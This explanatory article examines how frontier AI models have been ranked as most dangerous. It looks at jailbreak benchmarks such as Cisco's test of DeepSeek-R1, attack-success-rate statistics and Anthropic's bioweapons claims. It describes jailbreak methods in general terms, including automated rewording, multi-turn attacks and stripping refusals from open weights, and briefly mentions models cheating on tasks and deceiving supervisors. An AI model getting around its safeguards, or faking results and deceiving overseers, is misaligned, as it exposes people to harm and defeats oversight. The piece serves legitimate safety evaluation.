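# Public rankings of the most dangerous frontier AI model and the evidence behind them

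## What can make one AI model more dangerous than another

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. In January 2025 DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, failed to refuse any of the 50 harmful requests in a test. Since then company heads, security firms, government evaluators and independent trackers have publicly named different frontier models as the most dangerous or the least safe. They disagree partly because new models have been released and partly because they use "dangerous" to mean different things: how much harm a model could help someone do, how often it refuses, how much its provider's filters block, and whether anyone can download the model and remove its refusals and filters.

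### Capability, refusals, filters and weights

A model's dangerous capabilities are what it can do towards serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack, when it does not refuse. Evaluators estimate them with exam questions and practical tasks. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that models almost never refuse to answer. This matters because a model that refuses a question gets the same score as one that cannot answer it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) faced the same problem in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It tested three American models without their providers' filters to measure capabilities, then tested the public versions, with filters, to measure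 safeguards.

A capable model adds little danger if a search engine gives the same help. A model's marginal uplift is the help it gives beyond what other models and public sources already give. Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, describes one way to measure it in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026). An automated searcher collects what a competent person could find in public sources in a comparable time, and graders score only what the model adds to that. Of the 27 models in Hadley's pilot, 15 produced at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available online. Hadley treats capability as the upper limit on the help a model could give. How much of that help reaches a user depends on the model's safeguards.

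There are two kinds of safeguards, and the difference matters a great deal for the rankings. Refusal training changes the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, so that the model itself declines harmful requests. System-level safeguards are the filters, classifiers and monitors that a provider runs around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between safeguards "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that work while the model is in use.

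An outside tester often cannot tell whether the model or a provider's filter stopped a request. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held five-round conversations on chemical and biological topics with twelve commercial models, pressing harder each round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 returned nothing, not even an error message, in 78.6% of turns. The most likely explanation, which Jin and colleagues also favour, is a filter on the provider's side. If so, the tester learns that the service blocked the exchange but not what the model would have written.

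Whether a determined user can remove either safeguard depends on access to the model's weights. Most people use a model as a hosted service, through its provider's app or programming interface, and the provider can monitor use, add filters or withdraw the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Whoever runs it can leave out the filters, and can remove the refusals through further training or by editing the weights directly. Hadley's pilot included two open-weight models whose refusals third parties had already removed. They complied with 89% and 100% of the harmful requests. Removing refusals can also damage a model's abilities, and how well it works on the largest models is less certain.

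*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. This lag somewhat limits the damage they can do. Closed weights don't guarantee safety either, because thieves may steal them and some providers let customers train a hosted model further. Bowen and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly used this service to undo a model's refusals.

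### How a jailbreak test works

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the parts of a jailbreak test formally. The tester begins with a list of harmful requests. An attack then rewrites each request or changes the settings under which the model runs; for a baseline, the tester sends the requests unaltered. The model responds, and a judge, which can be a person or a program, marks each response 1 for a successful attack or 0 for a failure. With *n* requests, and one response to each, the attack success rate is the average mark:

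$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i, P_i)$$

Here *P* is a request, *R* is the model's response after the attack, and *J* is the judge's mark. If the judge marks all 50 responses in a test as successes, the rate is 100%.

The formula's result therefore depends on what the judge counts as a success. The loosest rule counts any response without a stock refusal phrase. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared that rule with two other judges on the same attacks, using 50 harmful requests and three small open-weight models, or 150 cases for each attack. One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. The loose rule counted 144 of the 150 cases (96.0%) as successes. The second judge, a classifier trained on human preferences between answers, counted 94. The third, a language model instructed to check whether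 an answer was specific and convincing, counted 4 (2.7%).

Nguyen and colleagues found the reason when they read the 50 final responses that the classifier had selected from one of the models, and saw that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These models are far from the frontier, so the percentages themselves are not evidence about today's leading systems. The useful finding is how much the judges differed on a single attack.

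A stricter judge narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a specific and convincing answer can still be wrong. CAISI scores how often a model complies with sensitive biology requests and how much relevant detail it gives, but states that this benchmark does not assess accuracy. Its results also show that compliance and relevant detail do not always rise together. The best public jailbreaks often lowered the amount of relevant detail in the answers of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures accuracy using questions with known answers. It reports the share of prompts on which the jailbreak gets past the refusal, and the "jailbreak tax", which is the accuracy lost on those prompts as a fraction of the model's accuracy without any jailbreak.

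An attack success rate on its own measures willingness to answer, meaning how often a judge accepts a model's response as an answer. A model that replied to every request with confident nonsense could score 100%, while one that refused nine requests in ten and answered the tenth with a correct and complete plan for an attack would score 10%.

### An invented example

Capability and refusal vary separately in real models. Bowen and colleagues tested four 2024 models on the chemistry questions, then asked them 39 open-ended versions that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and had lower multiple-choice scores, at 55% and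 45%. If the highest tolerable chemistry score is 60%, GPT-4o is the worst of the four on both counts and o1 is acceptable only behind a well-guarded service. If the limit is 80%, all four pass on capability. Bowen and colleagues offer both limits as illustrations, and their data don't establish which one is right.

Made-up figures show more clearly how the ranking can turn over. Both models in the table are invented, as are all the percentages.

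| Figure used for the ranking | Invented model A | Invented model B | Ranks as more dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level harmful tasks it can do | 10% | 60% | B |
| Harmful requests it answers | 100% | 10% | A |
| Product of the two | 10% | 6% | A |
| Product if an attack makes B answer half of all requests | 10% | 30% | B |
| Product if a user removes all refusals | 10% | 60% | B |

Suppose model A answers every harmful request in a jailbreak test and model B answers one in ten, but A's answers are competent 10% of the time and B's 60%. A looks ten times worse on the test, and it still gives competent help more often, on an estimated 10% of harmful requests against B's 6%. No attack can raise A's figure, because A already answers everything, but B overtakes A if an attack makes it answer more than one request in six. If B's weights are open, people can remove its refusals, so a worst-case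 ranking can compare only how often the models' answers are competent.

Multiplying the figures assumes that B is just as likely to be competent on the requests it answers as on the ones it refuses, and there is no strong reason to expect that. Suppose B could carry out 60 of 100 requests and answers 10. If competence and answering are independent, B answers 6 requests that it can carry out. If refusal training has concentrated on exactly the requests where B's help would be useful, that number could be zero. If B can carry out all 10 requests it answers, it ties with A. The answer rate at which B passes A also depends on this overlap. Under independence, B passes A when it answers more than one request in six, but the threshold could be as low as 10% or as high as 50%.

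An attack can also reduce the model's capabilities, which breaks the assumption in another way. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks against Anthropic's Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. If model B lost as much as Haiku, its 60% would fall to about 40%, and it would need to answer one request in four to overtake A. If it lost as much as Opus, the threshold would be about 18%, close to one in six. Since the stronger models lost less, a ranking that ignores this loss understates how dangerous the strongest models are relative to weaker ones. The result may not carry over to longer work. In a preliminary experiment on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6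 without refusals lost 40% under some of the same attacks.

Jin and colleagues made a real measurement with much the same structure. They sent up to 200 open-ended chemistry and biology queries to each of twelve models, recorded the share that each model or its provider withheld, and had another model score the severity of the answers from 0 to 100. Their "expected harm" is the share of queries answered times the average severity. Because they score severity only on the answers given, this product needs no independence assumption and equals the average over all queries, with each withheld query counted as zero. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, released in 2023, answered every query at an average severity of 69.6, so its expected harm was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least a technological generation newer, withheld 10.5% of queries but wrote more severe answers, averaging 77.1, so its expected harm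 was nearly the same, at 69.0.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest severity of any model, 78.0, but it withheld 18% of queries, which lowered its score to 63.9, safer than GPT-3.5-Turbo. Only 1 of those 18 percentage points came from refusals in words, and the other 17 were empty responses. When Jin and colleagues assumed that the model would have answered the queries with empty responses at its usual severity, its score rose to 77.2, well above GPT-3.5-Turbo. This recalculation again relies on a form of the independence assumption, since the withheld answers might have been much more or much less severe than usual. The score of 63.9 therefore describes the service that Anthropic's customers get, while 77.2 is a guess at how dangerous the underlying model is.

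Even so, the severity scores are a weak guide to danger. The rubric scores answers on completeness, practicability, novelty and how accessible the required resources are, but not on correctness. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 44.0% of the chemistry knowledge questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 79.5%, yet their severity scores differ by only 3.2 points. The scale seems to reward answers for seeming useful. The automated judge also scored answers an average of 18.4 points higher than three human experts did, and Jin and colleagues use it only to rank models.

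### Danger from a model's own conduct

All of these quantities concern misuse, in which a person seeks the model's help to do harm. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, for instance by cheating on a task and reporting success, or by deceiving the people who supervise it. This kind of danger is a separate quantity. A jailbreak test starts from a harmful request, so it gives no information about what a model does with a harmless one. A model that refuses every question about weapons could still falsify its own test results.

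Bowen and colleagues limit their proposal to misuse and concede that capability tests may reveal little about a model that schemes. Several companies also separate these two kinds of risk in their safety frameworks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Google lists misuse and misalignment under different headings, and xAI does the same with malicious use and loss of control.

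## January 2025: DeepSeek-R1 fails all 50 prompts in a jailbreak test

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding, and its training reportedly cost about $6 million. On 31 January Cisco published a jailbreak test in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. The testers came from the University of Pennsylvania and Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought the year before.

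### One automated attack on six models

Cisco drew the 50 prompts uniformly at random from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used a program to attack six models with them. Cisco describes the program as more capable than Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method its researchers had presented the year before. In that method, a language model keeps rewording a request and dropping the unpromising versions until the target complies. A prompt counted as a success if the program found any jailbreak for it. More attempts can therefore raise the success rate but not lower it, and Cisco did not publish how many attempts the program was allowed.

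Cisco ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next word, to make the results repeatable. Software separated refusals from answers, and people checked the jailbreaks. The test cost less than $50.

The trade press repeated the numbers from Cisco's chart, with some errors. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists the six models. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's reasoning model. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives 96% for Llama, but lists GPT-4o's 86% under "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that doesn't exist. HackSignal's *DeepSeek AI Model Shows Critical Security Flaws in Cisco Testing* gives 64% for Gemini, but it is a less reliable source and gets Claude's rate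 wrong. Cisco calls the OpenAI model both o1-preview and o1, which are different versions, but names o1-preview in its description of the method.

| Model | Prompts jailbroken, of 50 | Attack success rate | Prompts blocked | p-value against R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 | 100% | 0 | |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 2 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 7 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 18 | below 0.0001 |
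| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 32 | below 0.0001 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 37 | below 0.0001 |

Most headlines were about DeepSeek alone. Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) gave only one other model's attack success rate for comparison, o1-preview's 26%. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* called R1 the least secure mainstream model to have undergone this kind of testing, but also reported Llama's 96% rate. CX Today, however, pointed out that R1 had not done considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

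### What 50 prompts can show

Suppose that the attack would work against R1 on a share *r* of all the prompts Cisco could have drawn. The chance that it works on every one of 50 random prompts is then *r* multiplied by itself 50 times. If *r* were 90%, a clean sweep would happen about once in 200 tests. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *r* at which that chance is 5%:

$$r^{50} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = 0.05^{1/50} \approx 0.942$$

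This is a strong result about R1 on its own. Under this attack, R1 fails on at least about 94% of prompts like these.

Comparing R1 with another model takes a different calculation, because all six models faced the same 50 prompts. A prompt on which both models failed can't show which of them is weaker. Only the prompts where one failed and the other held can do that, and if the two models were equally weak, each of those prompts would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin flip. Normally this calculation needs the results prompt by prompt. Here the totals are enough: R1 failed everything, so every prompt that another model blocked counts against R1. If the other model blocked *k* prompts, the chance of a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, is

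$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k}$$

Llama blocked two prompts, which gives p = 0.5. If the two models were equally vulnerable, both of those prompts would favor the same model half the time, so the test gives no real evidence that R1 was weaker than Llama. GPT-4o blocked seven, which gives p = 0.016 and is decent evidence that R1 was weaker than GPT-4o under this attack. A model had to block at least six of the 50 prompts to differ significantly from R1 at the usual 5% level.

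Llama and GPT-4o are five prompts apart, and so are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Even if every disagreement within a pair favored the same model, p would be about 0.06, so the test can't establish that GPT-4o resisted better than Llama, or o1-preview better than Claude. It does show that Claude and o1-preview resisted far better than R1, Llama and GPT-4o.

Fifty prompts were too few to tell whether Llama was as weak as R1. If Llama had blocked 4% of all 400 text prompts in HarmBench and R1 had still blocked none, the p-value for the difference would have been about 0.00003. At Cisco's cost per prompt, running the full set would have cost less than $400.

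The p-values and the lower bound also account only for luck in the choice of prompts, not for errors in judging. If the human checkers wrongly accepted two of R1's answers as harmful, correcting those errors would leave R1 tied with Llama.

### What the prompts ask for

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 text prompts and 110 prompts paired with an image. Of the text prompts, 200 are plain harmful requests, 100 are requests that refer to an accompanying background passage, and 100 ask for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. The prompts cover seven categories: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm.

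Except on the copyright prompts, an attack counts as successful if the model clearly tries to do what the request asks, even if it does so badly, for example by writing malicious code with errors in it. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities, so Cisco's 100% doesn't measure how good R1's answers were.

A single average over evenly sampled prompts also gives the same weight to a persuasive false article about an election as to instructions for a chemical weapon. Two models could have the same failure rate even if one failed mainly on insults and the other mainly on weapons.

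Copyright prompts would normally distort the average further, since they make up a quarter of the text prompts and a random 50 should contain 12 or 13 of them. But Cisco's sample covered only six of the seven groups. Dyos lists misinformation, chemical recipes, cybercrime, harassment, and harmful and illegal content among R1's answers, which leaves copyright as the missing group. The chance of a random 50 containing no copyright prompts is less than one in a million, so Cisco most likely left them out before sampling. If so, its results apply to the other 300 prompts or some part of them, not to all 400 as its description implies.

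DeepSeek published its own HarmBench results in a version of its technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that dates from April 2025 or later. Without its filters, R1 gave a safe response to 35.0% of the prompts, against 72.7% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed the gap to copyright, since R1 readily wrote out lyrics. But if DeepSeek used all 400 text prompts, the copyright ones could account for at most 25 of the 65 percentage points of unsafe responses. When DeepSeek left R1's visible reasoning out of the evaluation, the safe share rose from 35.0% to 58.0%, so a good deal of the harmful content was in the reasoning steps. Cisco did not specify whether it judged R1's reasoning or only the final answers.

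The chemical and biological prompts matter most to a claim about danger, and on those Cisco's breakdown by type of harm shows R1, Llama and GPT-4o doing equally badly. As R1 failed every prompt, the other two must have failed all of these as well. There can't have been many. Fifty prompts spread over six groups come to about eight each, and eight failures out of eight are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. (The following week Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a claim about DeepSeek and bioweapons that rested on a different test.)

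A successful jailbreak does not show how much the answer would help a user. Mazeika and colleagues checked how easily a person could find the same help online. One author searched for answers to 20 prompts from each of three sets, with ten minutes of Google. The author found answers to none of the HarmBench prompts that come with background passages, but to half of those from AdvBench, an older set. HarmBench's 200 plain requests are modelled on sets like AdvBench, so a jailbreak on many of them may give a user little more than a search engine would.

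### Whether cheap training weakened R1

Cisco suggested that the model failed because DeepSeek's low-cost methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it named were reinforcement learning (training by reward), step-by-step reasoning, and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs.

Cisco could not test this because its six models came from five companies and differed in nearly everything. Some of its results also point the other way. o1-preview is a reasoning model too, yet it resisted the jailbreaks best, while Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, which were not low-budget models, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is the least plausible of the three explanations. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, but it did so after training R1, so this could not have affected R1 itself.

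DeepSeek made a fairer comparison in its own report, testing R1 against DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same base model and differs only in its later training. Its staff wrote 560 questions in Chinese, translated them into English, and had GPT-4o label the answers to all 1,120 as safe, unsafe or refused. Without any attack, and without filters, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time and V3 17.6%. DeepSeek then attached jailbreak texts to the questions, chosen at random from a collection of 2,232. The unsafe share rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3.

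So something in R1's later training left it much easier to jailbreak than V3. The low cost of the base model can't be the reason, because V3 has the same base. Training for reasoning may have weakened R1's refusals, or DeepSeek may have spent less effort on teaching it to refuse, and these two remaining explanations are hard to separate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) also found some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and leans towards the second explanation, noting that R1 had not had extensive safety training.

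*Weakest Link in the Chain* (2025), however, found R1 less vulnerable than DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. Across 35 kinds of attack probe, the success rate was 34.94% against R1 and 39.14% against the non-reasoning model. Reasoning made almost no difference to the Qwen models in the same test. These results count against any general claim that reasoning makes a model less safe, but they don't overturn DeepSeek's own result, because an average over 35 probes can hide a large weakness to a few of them.

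The best evidence for the wearing-away explanation comes from small models, where researchers can test the same model before and after training. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that a model distilled from R1 was less safe than the original model in every safety test, and it recommends further safety training after distillation. *OpenThoughts* (2025) similarly found that Qwen2.5 models scored worse on HarmBench after training on reasoning examples that included nothing about safety. A developer can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals this way, and whether it adds safety examples afterwards probably matters more than the size of its budget. Reasoning can even help. In a later test of 15 models, Cisco found that the success rate of multi-message attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on.

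### Objections to the test

One complaint in the comments under Cisco's post was that R1 is an open research model, not meant for commercial deployment, while users reach o1 and Claude only through their companies' own systems. The complaint has some merit. Mazeika and colleagues found in 2024 that Anthropic's and Google's programming interfaces applied filters that a tester couldn't switch off. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a comparison from the same month as Cisco's, had the same problem. R1 gave ten times as many unsafe answers as OpenAI's o3-mini, but a safeguard had rejected 44.8% of the inputs, apparently before they reached o3-mini.

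DeepSeek's own filter checks conversations for suspicious keywords, then uses V3 to decide whether to withdraw the answers in those it flags. DeepSeek reported that this filter cut R1's unsafe share under jailbreaks from 85.9% to 4.3%, while rejecting 87.3% of the attempts. A company that put R1 behind a similar filter could have offered a service that did better on this test than unfiltered GPT-4o. For anyone who runs the weights without a filter, Cisco's 100% is still the relevant figure.

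Other readers pointed out that American models had done almost as badly. The statistics support this for Llama. The gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 was also small, at 14 points, but it is probably not due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, however, blocked most of the prompts.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the result. It sells guardrails for AI applications, and its post recommends that companies buy third-party guardrails and names Cisco's own product, AI Defense. Some readers took the study for marketing or an attempt to belittle a competitor of American companies. The best reply is that DeepSeek, which had the opposite interest, also found that jailbreaks got unsafe answers from its unfiltered model most of the time.

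The two tests got very different results for GPT-4o, though. DeepSeek's jailbreaks got unsafe answers from it 30.4% of the time, while Cisco's attack succeeded on 86% of prompts. The tests used different questions, judges and attacks, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o. DeepSeek attached ready-made texts to its questions, while Cisco's program searched for attacks that worked. If that is the main reason for the gap, R1 is much easier to jailbreak than GPT-4o and Llama only for attackers who make little effort, and persistent attackers succeed nearly as often against the other two.

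### Seven attack methods, June 2025

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, compared the two families under seven methods, one of which is to make the harmful request directly, using HarmBench and its automatic judge. The DeepSeek models in the study are distilled versions with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, not R1 itself, which has 671 billion. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for the largest of them and for two versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

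| Method | DeepSeek distilled, 32B | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 40.0 | 20.9 | 9.7 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 41.2 | 12.1 | 2.6 |
| Prompts drafted by a model without feedback | 34.4 | 18.9 | 12.7 |
| Persuasive rewording | 19.4 | 17.0 | 11.6 |
| Optimised text carried over from other models | 39.3 | 22.5 | 22.3 |
| Repeated rewording against the target itself | 36.7 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
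| Prompts from a search run against GPT-4 | 52.8 | 55.8 | 57.7 |

The DeepSeek model did worse than both versions of GPT-4 on the first five methods, and much worse against jailbreaks written by people. On repeated rewording, it ranked between the two. On the last method, all five DeepSeek models, with rates from 36.9% to 52.8%, did better than both versions of GPT-4.

That reversal is weaker than it looks because the test put GPT-4 at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues took the GPT figures from the HarmBench paper. For this method, Mazeika and colleagues had searched for prompts that worked on GPT-4, then reused them on every other model. An attack tuned to one model tends to work best against that model. The method is closely related to the one Cisco built on, but Cisco doesn't appear to have reused prompts across models.

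Wu and colleagues credit DeepSeek's resistance to its "mixture of experts" design, in which only some parts of the network work on each word. But the distilled models are retrained versions of Qwen and Llama models that don't have that design. The study's original text also puts this attack's success rates against DeepSeek often below 1%, while its table shows none under 36%. A later version of the paper changes the result for repeated rewording, and in its table GPT-4 does far better than DeepSeek on that attack too. The new GPT-4 figures, 22.5% and 22.3%, are identical to those for optimised text two columns over, which looks like a copying mistake.

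The ranking also depends on the type of harm. Averaged over the attacks, the DeepSeek models complied with about 64% of misinformation prompts and the GPT models with about 21%. On chemical and biological prompts, Wu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek models did better, with no successful jailbreaks. That zero is hard to believe, since one of their worked examples shows a DeepSeek model writing out steps for making a banned pesticide. GPT-4 did worse on copyright, partly because HarmBench counts a violation only if the model reproduces the text. A small model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics therefore passes even if it doesn't refuse.

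Cisco's test of 15 later models shows the same dependence on the attack method, with a single tester and a cleaner design. Cisco attacked each model with single messages and with conversations over several messages. Single messages succeeded 2.19% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while conversations succeeded 11.16% and 24.68% of the time. The success rate was more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without its reasoning mode, but it was lower for all three of Amazon's Nova models.

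## February 2025: Anthropic's chief executive calls DeepSeek the worst on bioweapons questions

Five days after Cisco published its test, the podcast ChinaTalk released an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. When the host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek, Amodei called its staff talented engineers and urged them to take the risks of AI seriously. He then described Anthropic's national security tests, which check whether a model can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or can't easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

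He immediately added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way," though he thought they might be later that year or the next. He hoped first that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, and second that they would take the risks seriously wherever they worked.

### Knowing and refusing

Amodei claimed both that the model could produce rare information about bioweapons (capability) and that it did not decline to (safeguards). He gave only the missing safeguards as his reason for "worst". This is a little odd, because he described a capability test but reported no capability result from it. The host also seems to have thought the remark was about safeguards. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025) lists DeepSeek's "willingness to generate information about bioweapons" among the episode's topics.

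Amodei's wording suggests that the model produced some of the rare information, but doesn't establish it, because a model that readily gave wrong answers to every question would also have no blocks.

His caveat makes most sense if the complaint was about DeepSeek's failure to refuse. If no model in early 2025 could help much with a bioweapon, that failure did little immediate harm. The worry was that DeepSeek's later, more capable models wouldn't refuse either. That worry is reasonable, but it is a forecast about the company and doesn't make the February 2025 model more dangerous than its rivals.

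Amodei also raised the point as a reason to worry about "AI system autonomy", meaning harm from a model's own actions. A bioweapons test measures misuse, so it can't show much about autonomy.

### What Anthropic left out

Amodei did not say which version he meant. He referred to "the DeepSeek models" and then to "the DeepSeek model", and the company had released V3 in December and R1 in January. The version matters because DeepSeek's own tests and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* both found R1 less safe than V3.

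Amodei also did not explain how Anthropic had accessed the model. The downloadable weights come without a filter, so "no blocks whatsoever" is believable if Anthropic tested those. DeepSeek's app did have blocks of some kind. In ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*, Victor Shih, a China scholar at the University of California San Diego, described using the app to look up Chinese generals. It answered three queries and refused from the fourth on. If Anthropic tested the app, Amodei's claim would mean that DeepSeek filtered questions about generals but not questions about bioweapons, which is a more serious charge than releasing weights without a filter.

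He did not share the prompts, how many there were, or any scores, and he did not explain who or what judged the answers. The comparison group, "basically any model we'd ever tested", could mean earlier Claude models or could include other companies' systems. If Anthropic tested American models through their public services, some of their refusals may have come from filters, which would make the comparison with DeepSeek's unfiltered weights lopsided. The group presumably left out research versions of Claude without refusal training, which would also have had no blocks.

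Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of questions about rare bioweapons information could help someone who wanted to know where to look. Anthropic later gave another reason, that developers could game a test they had seen. Neither reason justifies withholding the model's name or a count of refusals, and Anthropic published both within five months.

### The written versions

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan (Anthropic, 2025). This time it named R1, and wrote that the model had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the malicious intent was clear. That is a weaker claim than Amodei's "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". Either he had exaggerated in conversation or he was describing another model or set of questions.

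Anthropic also wrote in the submission that DeepSeek "does not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". One paragraph earlier, it had reported "concerning improvements" in the capacity of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support parts of bioweapons development. So by Anthropic's own account, Claude had more worrying abilities than DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek had weaker refusals.

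The first numbers came in June, when Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (Clark, 2025) covers both R1 and R1-0528, an update DeepSeek released in late May. The pathogen score in the table is a total over a set of evaluations on designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. The refusal figures are based on 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that experts had rated as concerning.

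| Model | Released | Pathogen score, of 100 | Questions refused, of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 17 | no figure |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 | no figure |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 | 12 or 13 |

(Clark gave refusals of 13 and 12 for "Claude 4 models" without matching them to the two models in that family, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.)

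The gap is probably real, even though the set has only 24 questions. If all the models faced the same questions, the calculation used for Cisco's test also applies here. If R1-0528 refused only questions that the Claude model with 12 refusals also refused, the two models differ on eight questions, all in Claude's favor, and the p-value is 0.008. If R1-0528's four refusals were all on questions that Claude answered, the models differ on 16 questions, 12 of them in Claude's favor, and the p-value rises to 0.08. Against the Claude model with 13 refusals, the p-value stays below 0.05 however the refusals overlap.

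R1-0528 refused less than Claude, but it still refused one question in six. Clark wrote that it fell well short of an "expected 50% refusal threshold", but he did not explain where that threshold came from. The Claude models, at 54% and 50%, only just met it, so they answered about half of the questions that experts had found concerning. That might be fine, because some of those questions may have legitimate uses. A model that refused every question about pathogens would score best on this test but be useless to a virologist. Anthropic would have had to publish results on harmless biology questions too for readers to tell good judgment from over-refusal (declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones).

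The table doesn't clearly show that R1-0528 is the more dangerous model. Multiplying each model's pathogen score by the share of questions it answered gives about 18 for R1-0528 and at least 37 for Claude Sonnet 4. This check is too crude to be an estimate, because the scores and answer rates come from different questions and Claude probably refused the worst ones. But these figures would put DeepSeek ahead only under a strong assumption about which questions Claude refused.

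One result complicates the picture. On the hardest questions of one bioweaponization test, both companies' models beat human experts, and R1 beat the newest Claude models. Clark called this an interesting exception and gave no cause. One possibility is that Claude refused some of those questions and lost the points. If so, the exception is about refusals after all. If Anthropic used versions that don't refuse, R1 really did know more in the place where knowledge matters most, and that would be the best support so far for the capability half of Amodei's remark. (On most of Anthropic's other biodefense evaluations, R1-0528 did about as well as a Claude model from October 2024, or worse.)

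Clark addressed the subject again in September, in written answers to members of the committee. Representative Haley Stevens had said in a question that Claude "consistently" refuses the requests that R1 answers. Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, did not correct her, but he repeated the counts of 13 and 12 out of 24, which do not amount to consistent refusal. He also wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks", though they frequently complied with harmful requests. Amodei had made the same caveat less firmly in February.

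Anthropic's testimony to a Senate subcommittee in December did not repeat the ranking. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, said that leading Chinese developers do not commonly publish the steps they take against misuse in areas such as dangerous biology. This claim is easier to check than Amodei's because anyone can look for the documents. Chhabra also described an espionage campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's own Claude Code against about 30 organizations. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign, which it could do because Claude is a hosted service. DeepSeek cannot do this when someone runs a copy of R1 on their own computer.

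### How the press retold it

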